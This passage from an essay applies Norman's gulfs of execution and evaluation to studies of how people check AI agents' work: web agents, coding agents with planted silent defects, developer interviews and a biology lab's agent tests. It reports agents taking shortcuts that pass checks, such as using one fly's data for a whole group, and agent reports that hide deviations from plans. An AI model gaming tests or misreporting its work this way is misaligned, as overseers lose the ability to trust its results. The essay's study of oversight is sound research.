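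Their figures support this better for the explanations than for the reasoning. People who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. An explanation that defended the answer raised these figures to 74% and 58%. The model's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers to 75% but left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%, so it did help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The danger was greatest among people who called the reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers that came with it, and only 56% of their judgements were right.

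Palod and colleagues also tried giving arguments both for and against each answer. People accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, a difference of a few points could be chance, but this was the only format that beat showing the answer alone by more than that for both right and wrong answers.

### Faster and more confident

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. The redesigned display marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. It also linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant passage in the trace and to a screenshot on which the researchers had highlighted the relevant part.

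Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They judged four with the redesigned display and four with the ordinary trace, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely.

The researchers report results as Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 41 seconds less on average with the redesigned display. The typical spread of individual times was about 62 seconds, which gives a $g$ of $-0.65$ after the correction.

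| Measure | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they caught an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.37 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Together, the accuracy figures and confidence averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole improvement in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the ordinary trace. The redesigned display helped participants find errors faster, but they did not find more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

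These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which is compatible with a substantial improvement or a decline. The interval for time spent when participants caught an error includes zero, and the interval for confidence when they missed one, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes it. All the participants worked at a large technology firm. The answers came from older models, GPT-4o in the comparison of summaries and GPT-5 here, and the researchers deliberately made half or more of them wrong. The studies are therefore weak evidence of how often people accept a wrong answer from a current agent in ordinary use.

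Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design. Their display selects the web pages that an agent relied on, restores its filters and searches, highlights the evidence, and lets the user work with the live page. In a test with 14 people, those who reached the right answer took 130 seconds with this display and 168 with ordinary source links. Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 19 times out of 28 with the display and 17 out of 28 with the links. Some participants only checked that the agent had taken the expected steps. According to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), programmers were also often highly confident while missing hidden defects in code.

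A third design gave no clear result. *ReTrace* (2025) compared two visualizations of a model's reasoning with the raw text, and people judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly with all three. The questions were so easy that no display could have helped much.

### Does it help to show the goal?

The fourth prediction was that showing the state in terms of the user's goal helps, while showing more of the machine's process does not. The comparison of summaries seems to support both parts. People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which mostly showed the process, and the most with the specification, which mostly described the goal.

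But participants using the specification also needed to see the agent's process. They went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One complained that the specification broke up the context, and others found errors by using gaps in the agent's process. The specification may have worked partly because it gave people specific things to look up in the trace. If so, process information helps once people know what they are looking for, and the second part of the prediction is too strong.

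The redesigned display tests only the first part, because participants had the full trace with both displays. The redesign showed participants the goal as a list of requirements, but they still did not catch more errors. This weakens the prediction, leaving only the more limited claim that a display organized around the goal can save time.

One reason for the poor result may be that the requirement lists relied on the agent's own account. The researchers wrote the lists by hand to imitate an automatic system's output, and if the trace wrongly showed that a requirement was met, they marked it as met. In Hutchins and colleagues' water tank, a display of the rate of rise helps because it comes from a real measurement of the water. A green tick based on an agent's mistaken report is easy to compare with the goal but wrong, like a rate calculated from a broken gauge. Such ticks may have increased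 people's confidence in wrong answers.

This suggests a narrower prediction, that goal-based displays help people catch errors when the information shown comes from the world rather than from the agent's description of it. Zhang and colleagues' display comes closer to this because it shows the actual web pages, but two more correct judgements out of 28 is weak support. An agent that searched Highland Park instead of Detroit can produce a real page with real prices, and the user still has to notice the wrong city. The results for arguments on both sides suggest that a display may also need to give people reasons to doubt the answer, not just evidence for it.

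Under the strict rule, a state is legible if people can say, when asked directly, whether the goal is met. Participants with the redesigned display could do that for only 13 of 24 wrong answers, so the state was not legible and their misses are not evidence against the account. But the study measured missed errors with the same question that tests legibility, so under this rule no result could have been evidence against the account. A fairer test would first ask participants about particular facts, such as whether the agent found the youth price, and then check whether those who knew the facts still accepted the answer.

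### When the standard changes

In Norman's account, a person compares a result with a goal, which works only if the goal stays the same during the comparison. His letter writer formed several intentions but always wanted a letter that looked right. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study often changed their goals. Some added dishes to the order after seeing the menu, and others asked for a different format once they had the list of recipes. One received five of the six tuna recipes, noticed that one was missing, and decided that five was "probably good enough".

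*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. People needed criteria to grade the output of language models, but they discovered many of those criteria only by grading. On this view, users normally change their standards as they find out what they want, and they cannot avoid this by writing a better request.

A less favourable explanation is that people adapt their standards to whatever they are shown. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this possibility after finding that some criteria faded once people had seen outputs, perhaps because the outputs made other criteria seem more relevant. The user with five recipes may have realised that a complete list did not matter, or may have lowered the standard to fit what the agent delivered. Lowering the standard would close the gulf of evaluation but leave the error in place. Researchers could try to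 distinguish the two by asking users for their criteria before the agent starts and again a week after they have used the result.

Criteria drift also makes missed errors harder to count. In the first study, the researchers adjusted their definition of a correct result whenever a participant changed the task. For the later studies they chose questions with an agreed answer, but "insufficient information" was still a reasonable verdict on several. One of the researchers had to decide for which questions to accept it. The accuracy figures for the three displays depend on a fixed standard that people may not apply to their own tasks.

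### Misses on the evaluation side

Most of the failures in these studies were in interpreting and evaluating. Participants had the trace and the screenshots, though they did not always open them, and they took a sensible method or a ticked requirement as proof of a correct result. This supports the first prediction, that most missed errors arise on the evaluation side, better than the evidence from the pilots or the novices did. But the studies were bound to favour that prediction, because two of them gave participants someone else's request to check and the other did not count most omissions from the request as errors.

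The pizza order is evidence against the second prediction, that people miss uncommanded changes more often than commanded ones. The participant had asked for the extra items and could have compared the cart with what they intended, but relied on the log. As on Flight 007, nobody noticed that a change somebody wanted had not happened. The estimated youth price fits the prediction better, since no user had asked for an estimate, but half the users noticed it.

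None of the studies varied the delay before checking, so they do not test the third prediction. One participant did say that after missing a point in the trace, "it's hard for me to go back." Three users spotted the estimated price but never got the right total, which fits the fifth prediction, that people may see an error and still fail to correct it. Several participants wanted to return to the faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there, which Magentic-UI did not allow.

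The explanation that people rationally choose not to check fits the user who saw the unofficial website and carried on. It fits the results with the redesigned display less well, because people who knowingly skip a check should be less sure of the answer, and these participants were more confident about the errors they missed. Complacency is also an unlikely explanation for those results, since half the answers were wrong and participants had no long run of good results to rely on.

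The out-of-the-loop explanation implies that people who do part of the work will judge it better. In the experiment by He and colleagues, neither editing the plan nor approving or correcting each action as the assistant worked had this effect. Involvement made people less confident and the redesigned Magentic-UI display made people more confident, but neither made them clearly better at telling good work from bad.

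## Programmers checking code with hidden defects

People checking a web agent's answer often have little besides the agent's own account of its work. Programmers can run an agent's code on any input and see what it does, which should make the gulf of evaluation easier to cross. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dinithi Dissanayake and colleagues let programmers run an agent's code this way and recorded what they did. Many still submitted code with silent defects, which are errors that cause no visible failure and pass the checks provided.

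### Six tasks and three kinds of code

The experiment grew out of interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, several of whom judged an agent's output mainly by whether it seemed to work. One had checked carefully at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." It took an error, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist, for several to realise that they had not been checking.

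In the main study, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Six described themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Each task was to write a single function. Participants had a written brief listing all the requirements, an editor, a chat with the agent, and a panel where they could run the code on their own inputs. The agent wrote its code directly into the file.

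Participants also had to run and pass a set of automatic checks before they could move on. They could not see what the checks tested, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

The researchers controlled what the agent produced in the six tasks. Its code was correct in two, had a silent defect in two, and failed the checks in the other two, where a comment explained what was wrong. Participants did three tasks, one of each kind, then saw how their solutions had performed and did three more.

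| Task | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing: total each member's charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Tags: merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Separates them again while sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Waitlist: queue members by their earliest request | Keeps the request listed first | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
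| Equipment: report each machine's current status | Keeps the reading listed first | Readings out of order | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance: list who came to each class | Drops members from every class after their first | A member who came to two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Conflicts: merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that only touch | One class ending as the next begins | 1 of 12 |

One participant did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which leaves 71 attempts. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%.

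### A charge and its refund

In the billing task, the function had to work out what each member of a gym-like business owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. If a member's approved charges add up to $A$ and their refunds to $R$, the correct total is

$$T = A - R.$$

The agent's code treated a refund as a cancellation and ignored it, so it returned $T' = A$. The two totals differ by $R$, so a test without a refund can't expose the defect, however many charges it includes. Cancelled charges add nothing to either total, so testing one doesn't expose the defect either, although it is a sensible test because the brief mentions cancellations.

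Even if the test includes a refund, the programmer has to notice that the result is wrong. A test with only a \$50 refund should give −\$50, but the faulty code returns zero, which could seem reasonable. If the test pairs a \$50 charge with a \$50 refund, the total should obviously be zero, but the code returns \$50. Other combinations also produce a wrong total, but this one takes almost no arithmetic to check.

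The conflicts task had a much less noticeable defect. The code compared the start of one class with the end of the previous one using "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". It therefore combined a class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven into a single booking. Anyone testing the function with two classes that clearly overlapped, or two that were hours apart, would have seen correct results.

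### Where 43 attempts failed

Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, test runs and edits to work out how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | All attempts (71) | Round 1 (36) | Round 2 (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| A check aimed at a risk in this task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 15 | 20 |
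| Defect recognised | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Defect fixed by this route | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Defect fixed by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Very few participants accepted the compulsory pass without checking further. Of the 43 failed attempts, six had no extra check and 23 had only generic ones, such as running the example from the brief again or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five more, participants tested for a plausible problem that was not the one in the code. In another five, the output showed the defect but participants misread it. In the last four, participants recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

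In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never had a test result that revealed the defect. By a rough calculation, if everyone who had such a result had recognised the defect, and had then fixed it as often as the others did, the number of successes would have risen from 28 to about 32. If the 29 attempts without a targeted check had included one, and had then succeeded as often as the 40 that did, there would have been about 47 successes. The second figure is probably too high, because people who don't think of a good test may also be worse at interpreting its result.

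Participants fixed 51% of the defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They were no more likely to check, but they recognised the defect in eight more attempts. Five of the eight correspond to additional attempts with revealing evidence and three to fewer misreadings. The improvements in recognition and fixing were statistically significant, but the increases in targeted checks and revealing evidence were not, so the study can't establish that people got better at choosing tests. Participants had also just seen their first-round results, and one who had unexpectedly failed a task concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions".

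### A test needs its own intention

Norman's three stages of evaluation (perceiving, interpreting and evaluating) can begin only once there is something to perceive. In the billing task, the wrong total appeared only when someone ran the function on a list containing a refund. A programmer who never did that could read every number on the screen correctly and still miss the defect.

To produce that total, the programmer has to go through the execution stages of Norman's cycle. They form an intention (find out whether refunds reduce the total), specify an action (a list with one charge and one refund) and execute it. They can perceive, interpret and evaluate the output only after doing this. Most of the failed attempts went wrong at the intention stage, because the participant did not decide on anything specific to find out.

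Norman allows for this. His letter writer had to format the file before judging the new layout, and he says that evaluating an outcome "often leads to a new set of goals and intentions". But this extra work is often harder than it is in the letter example. One formatting command shows the whole page, and the writer doesn't need to suspect a particular fault before using it. Running a program shows only what it does with one input, which programmers have to choose from an enormous number of possibilities. To choose well, they need some idea of what might be wrong.

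The code was on the screen the whole time, which complicates this argument. Participants could have found the missing subtraction by reading, so some of the 29 may have looked at the faulty line and misunderstood it. A record of messages and test runs would not show that failure of interpretation. Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who did not, and they may have spent some of that time reading. The researchers also recorded where participants looked, but found no gaze pattern that reliably distinguished the two groups. The stage counts therefore describe what people visibly did, and the exact share of failures that occurred in choosing a test is uncertain.

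The coding is also somewhat uncertain. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first researcher 75% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, but a few attempts could easily have ended up in a neighbouring category.

Norman's chapter suggests a remedy, although he was writing about a different problem. He points out that visible options, such as menu items, help people form intentions by reminding them of what is possible. A display for checking code could do the same by listing the requirements in the brief and marking those that no test had covered. Dissanayake and colleagues recommend something similar but did not build it. In the tags task, one participant noticed without such help that "the supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior." The participant then wrote a test for that requirement, and it failed.

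### Confidence without detection

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 attempts (79%) where the silent defect survived, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it. It changed little in the second round, even though participants had by then seen how their earlier solutions performed.

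Seeing the code pass the automatic checks probably contributed to this confidence. One participant said of the checks and their own test cases, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." A generic check can add to this confidence by rerunning the same example, which gives the programmer another success without testing anything new.

Participants judged their own effort more accurately than their results. They rated the thoroughness of their checking at 4.14 on average when they caught a defect and 3.49 when they missed one. Among the sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ratings averaged 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. The ratings were less useful for comparing participants, because those who generally claimed to be more thorough did not necessarily check more.

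In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion about what the function should return, and asked whether the assertion was right. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if some condition is false. Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 for both.

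One example is a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The AI's assertion compares all pairs of numbers "if i != j", where i and j are the numbers themselves, not their positions in the list. The condition looks like a standard way to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it also skips pairs of equal numbers. For the list 1, 1 the function correctly returns "true", and the assertion rejects this answer because it has skipped the only pair. A reviewer has to think of a list with a repeated number to see the problem.

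Plain-language explanations made no overall difference to accuracy. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, yet they raised average confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 when there was no explanation. Kaufman and Murali also asked ten more developers to think aloud. These developers often compared each part of the assertion with the function's description, which would make it easier to notice a missing requirement than one that was present but slightly wrong.

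### Letting the tool choose the test

If people mainly fail to think of the right test, a tool that proposes one should help. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents such a tool, TiCoder, which generates several versions of a program along with possible tests, then asks the user whether a test matches what they want.

In one example, the user wants a function that accepts two lowercase words joined by an underscore, but some of the generated programs also accept three. The tool asks whether "aa_bb_cc" should count, the user says no, and the tool discards the programs that accept it. The user does not have to think of the three-word case in advance and only has to recognise the right answer.

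TiCoder prefers tests that divide the remaining programs as evenly as possible. If $G^+$ is the set of programs that pass a test and $G^-$ the set that fail it, the test's score is

$$s = \frac{\min(|G^+|, |G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|, |G^-|)}.$$

With ten programs, a test scores 1 if five pass and five fail, and 1/9 if nine pass and one fails. An even split is useful because the tool can discard half the programs whichever answer the user gives.

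In a study with 15 programmers, those using TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge AI-generated code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. This supports the idea that choosing a test is a large part of the difficulty. But if all ten programs ignore refunds, they give the same result on a refund test, so the formula gives that test a score of zero and it goes to the bottom of the list. The method is therefore better at finding mistakes that the model makes in only some versions than mistakes it makes every time.

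The results for assertions were worse than those for TiCoder, although both methods have people judge something an AI wrote. One possible reason is that TiCoder's questions are about a specific input, while an assertion states a general rule in code. "Should a \$50 charge and a \$50 refund come to zero?" is close to how someone thinks about a bill, so the semantic distance is short. However, nobody has compared the two formats on the same defects, and both studies used models that are now old.

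### Complacency after a single success

If people became complacent, they would check less after the agent had done well, and one result from the experiment seems to fit this closely. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

The second group had only six people, and two more successes would have tripled its rate. Catch rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the group's result depends partly on which tasks its members got. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for each task's average difficulty, but they call the result suggestive, and even that may overstate the evidence. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round fixed about 39% of the defects. The idea that a recent failure makes people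 careful and a success makes them careless again does not easily explain why people who had seen a failure two tasks earlier did so much worse than people who had not yet seen one in that round.

The experiment also lacked the conditions that usually produce complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been consistently reliable or consistently unreliable noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose automation alternated between the two. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concludes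 that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention.

The programmers worked on one task at a time, and the agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks. They also checked the code. Complacency could explain the six attempts without any extra check, and perhaps some of those with generic checks, because asking an agent to review its own work may be a token effort. It does not explain why people who put in more effort checked the wrong thing.

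Some participants also had little reason to make an effort. One said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check serious work more carefully. This is the rational refusal to pay for checking. Lijo's formula for it implies that enough minutes of checking, $V$, will find almost any defect. The stage counts suggest a less optimistic version,

$$p\left(1 - e^{-V/\kappa}\right),$$

where $p$ is the chance that a person's checks are of a kind that could expose the defect. However large $V$ becomes, this never exceeds $p$. Somebody who reruns the same example for an hour will not discover that refunds are missing.

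The times in the experiment are consistent with this but don't prove it. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, but part of the longer time went on fixing the code. Participants also did not catch the defect more often on the tasks that took them longer. They spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the billing task and caught it nine times out of twelve, but spent 8.7 minutes on the conflicts task and caught it once. Time may also help people think of new tests, in which case $p$ would grow with $V$ and raising the stakes would still help somewhat.

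### Skill and the habit of confirming

Lack of skill is a stronger alternative explanation. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no such relationship with success, so delegating work to agents did not seem to teach people how to find errors in it.

The percentages for beginners and advanced programmers come from 12 and 14 attempts respectively, and participants rated their own ability, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Skill could help programmers choose a test, because experienced programmers know that code often goes wrong at boundaries, but it could also help them understand a faulty line faster and repair it better. The published results relate skill only to whether people fixed the defect, so they do not show which of these effects mattered most.

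The effect of skill is compatible with Norman's account of the gulf of evaluation, because he expected training and experience to help people cross the gulfs. His account would be less plausible if skill had made no difference. Skill explains why two people with the same screen and the same brief perform differently, but it leaves much unexplained, since the advanced programmers still missed 43% of the defects.

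Research on software testing from long before coding agents suggests one reason programmers miss hidden defects. In two experiments, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, found that people mostly tested whether a program did what its specification described and rarely looked for cases that might prove it wrong. Psychologists call this a positive test strategy. Testers with more expertise or a more complete specification did this somewhat less. Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, found the bias in every condition they tried. When testers talked through their work, the specification largely determined which ideas they came up with.

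This would explain the two extremes in the table of tasks. The billing brief lists refunds among the things the function must handle, so anyone who tests each item will include one. The conflicts brief requires overlapping classes to be merged. A test with overlapping classes will pass, and only a test with classes placed exactly back to back, which should stay separate, can reveal the defect. The explanation fits the tags task less well, because half the participants missed the defect even though the brief required the function to ignore capitals.

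### What seeded defects leave out

Dissanayake and colleagues had to plant the defects to know exactly what each participant missed and which input would have revealed it. Naturally occurring errors may be quite different. The overall rate of 39% depends on the six defects chosen, and a set with more defects like the billing one or the conflicts one would have given a very different figure. The low rate for conflicts surprised the researchers because the differences between tasks had not appeared in their pilot.

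Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, compared planted errors with natural ones. They studied 917 students in an introductory programming course who prompted an AI model to write code. Students received code that failed hidden tests unchanged, but when the code passed, the system usually replaced it with a version that contained a small bug. Students saw which tests had failed, whether the error was natural or planted.

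Students more often edited the code directly when the bug was planted, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. With natural errors, they more often rewrote their prompt to add a constraint or special case they had left out. Students could see the failures they were repairing, so the comparison doesn't measure how often people miss them. But it shows that a study of planted defects is likely to omit the many natural errors that begin with the request, because a planted bug is usually a small fault in code that otherwise does what the user asked.

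The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also had advantages that people supervising agents often lack. Their brief stated every requirement, the function fitted on a screen, and each task lasted only minutes. In a large project, the programmer may not know all the requirements, and running a good test may take longer than writing the code. But professional teams have colleagues who review the code and much larger collections of tests, and unlike the participants, they have to live with the consequences of their mistakes.

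### When checking is itself a task

The experiment can't test the first prediction, that most missed errors arise on the evaluation side. The researchers wrote the requirements and planted the defects regardless of what participants asked for, so nearly every miss had to be a failure of evaluation. More usefully, the experiment showed that evaluation often failed through the kinds of difficulty associated with execution. Participants wanted to find out whether the code was right but could not turn that goal into a suitable action. Counting misses by gulf hides this unless the count also records what went wrong during the check.

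The fourth prediction was that seeing the system's state in terms of their goal helps people. Consistent with this, participants readily recognised faulty code when the checks failed and a comment identified the problem. The silent defects show that such a display must also make clear which part of the goal it covers. The Magentic-UI studies suggested that the display should be based on the actual state of the world, not the agent's description of it. The automatic checks did this by running the real code, but a pass was still misleading because it covered only part of the goal and the screen did not show which part.

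Participants fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised through targeted checks. The fifth prediction was that people fail to correct errors when they cannot foresee or undo the effects of a correction. That implies few such failures here, because edits to a short function are easy to reverse and their effects are easy to see, but the study had no harder-to-reverse task for comparison. It also did not test the predictions about uncommanded changes or delay. It did not include people who wrote the code themselves, so it can't show whether being out of the loop made the defects harder to find.

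Limited skill combined with a habit of seeking confirmation is the best of the rival explanations because it predicts which defects people will miss, at least in the clearest cases. Norman's stages do not predict this, but they are more useful for deciding what to change. They place the problem before the test runs, so a clearer display of the test's output would come too late to help.

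## Developers and scientists supervising agents at work

Developers who supervise agents professionally rarely have the complete briefs and short functions of the silent-defect experiment, and they have to decide how much to check each result. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 of them how they do this.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents every day, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. Confidentiality agreements made developers outside Microsoft reluctant to take part, so twelve of those interviewed worked there, as the researchers did.

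### Before, during and after the run

Developers do some of their oversight before they give the agent a task. They write a file of standing instructions about the project, list things the agent must never delete, or forbid it from using certain code libraries. One developer called the instruction file "the most important asset", while another had hardly touched the settings.

Developers often draft a plan with the agent. They divide the job into pieces small enough to test separately, and some write the few crucial lines themselves if the agent keeps misunderstanding what they want. One developer had learned not to leave an agent unsupervised on a large job, because it would make a technical decision in one part of the project, forget it, and make a different one hours later.

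Few developers watched the agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and the agent finished quickly. Developers who noticed trouble during a run relied on indirect signs, such as the run taking unusually long.

Most of the discussion was about reviewing the work afterwards, and the amount of review depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

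The interviewers asked about the time before, during and after a run, so this division of the work partly reflects their questions. The findings also rely on the developers' descriptions of their own habits, and nobody checked which errors they missed.

### Four shortcuts

Reviewing an agent's code is slow. One developer spent "quite a bit of time" figuring out code they had not written to change something as small as a font size. Each correction also requires another full review, because the agent may have changed something else. The developers had therefore adopted four shortcuts.

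The first was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did. One developer, who read the plan and the final result, said, "I don't care what it does in between." In Norman's terms, this means partly comparing the goal with the agent's intention instead of with the outcome. This is risky because agents' reports resembled their plans more closely as the work departed from those plans, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found.

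Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if the tests captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. That condition is hard to meet, and the programmers whose code had hidden defects had also seen it pass their checks.

Another shortcut was to skim. One developer looked at the name and inputs of each new function to see whether it seemed necessary, then checked that the agent's work matched the reasons it gave. The second check can't reveal that the agent misunderstood the request, because it relies on the agent's own explanation.

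Finally, developers trusted the agent more in areas they did not know. One released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This developer perceived everything on the screen but had little basis for interpreting it. Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

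Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. This is close to the explanation that people rationally decide checking is not worth the effort, but the study does not show whether the developers judged the risks correctly.

### Sheridan's loop and Norman's stages

Norman's stages describe a person using a machine. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's separate theory of human supervisory control describes people who direct automatic systems, such as autopilots and industrial robots. In this theory, the supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from what happened. The supervisor may return to teaching after an intervention, and uses what they learned to make the next plan.

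In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) examined how well this loop fits coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers spend about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects, then asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervised the agent. From these they derived seven stages, shown here beside the closest stages in Norman's model.

| Sheridan | With a coding agent | Nearest of Norman's stages |
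|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan | Set a goal, form an intention |
| Teach | Part of Plan at first, then Teach for corrections | Specify and execute the action |
| Monitor | Monitor, Wait, Review | Perceive, interpret, evaluate |
| Intervene | Teach, or Manual Fix | A new intention, and another round |
| Learn | Update Assets | None |

The first round of teaching happened during planning because an agent can act directly on a plan written in plain language. "The planning itself was the teaching," one participant said. Review became a separate step from monitoring because developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished. If they found a fault, they instructed the agent again or fixed it by hand.

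The researchers had shown participants Sheridan's model before they drew their diagrams, which may have made the diagrams more like the model. The researchers also applied the new stages to developers' discussions on Reddit. In an initial sample of 30 threads, they collected 366 passages about review and only 73 about monitoring. They had selected threads with a lot of discussion about supervision, so these counts reflect what developers discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time.

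One advantage of a theory built for supervisors is that it can account for a person who is not watching the agent. While they waited, some developers planned work for another agent, and one sometimes watched YouTube. This may be a sensible use of a supervisor's time, and the important decision is when to look again. Norman's cycle can only represent looking away as a failure to perceive the system's state.

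The other advantage is that it connects one task to the next. Norman's cycle ends when the person has evaluated the result, but a developer who keeps giving the same correction can make it permanent. Some added it to the agent's instruction file. Others wrote hooks, small programs that run automatically at a set point, for instance to test the code after every edit. One developer preferred hooks because "a hook is code; it fires every time", whereas an agent may come to ignore written guidance.

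In Sheridan's account, the supervisor learns from experience, but with agents the lesson often goes into a file. One developer told the agent to record its own mistakes in such a file, which may improve the next run without teaching the developer anything.

Norman's stages are more useful for explaining why a review fails. The developer who released code in Go had completed the supervisory loop's review stage, and only Norman's distinction between perceiving and interpreting shows what was missing. Park and colleagues' framework also does not predict which errors supervisors will miss. Developers on Reddit said careful planning left them less to correct later, but nobody has measured whether this is true.

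### One fly for the whole group

For scientists, a correct answer may not be enough, because the method determines whether the answer counts as evidence. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team was testing how well agents performed ordinary laboratory tasks. The team examined the agents' results and records after each run instead of watching the agents continuously.

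Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does. The agent can make errors when it turns the goal into a plan and when it turns the plan into actions. Norman's gulfs help explain why the user may not notice these errors.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. If fly $i$ moves at an average speed of $u_i$ with the light on and $w_i$ with it off, the difference for a group of $n$ flies is

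$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i - w_i).$$

The agent instead picked one fly with a large amount of data and used its speeds for the whole group. For that fly, $k$, the result was

$$D' = u_k - w_k.$$

The test accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, and the agent passed because fly $k$ happened to be typical. The team discovered the shortcut only when it examined how the agent had reached its answer. The same method would have given a wrong result for an unusual fly, and a scientist doing new research would have had no correct answer to compare it with.

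This is evidence against part of the fourth prediction, that showing the state in terms of the user's goal helps while showing more of the process does not. The final numbers were acceptable, and only the process revealed the fault. One could reasonably reply that using every fly was part of the goal, so a goal-based display should have shown whether every fly was used. But then such a display must include the process whenever the method matters, which makes the prediction much weaker.

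In another of the laboratory's tasks, process information came in a form that a scientist could use. The task was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging forward. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has already gone wrong.

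Some errors don't show up on the plot, though. Python numbers list items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The legs still alternate on the plot when this happens.

The team also debated how much of the method to include in the request. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the required output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps and helper functions. The supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. Ordinary users have a related problem at the gulf of execution. The agent may choose a bad method if they say little, but delegating saves them much less work if they specify everything.

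Reviewing the process also takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They point out that a confirmation prompt is usually easier to build than a clear record of the agent's actions.

### Approving commands

A confirmation prompt seems to be a good test of Norman's account because it shows the action before it happens and refusing takes one click. If people still approve dangerous actions, the two gulfs may not explain why.

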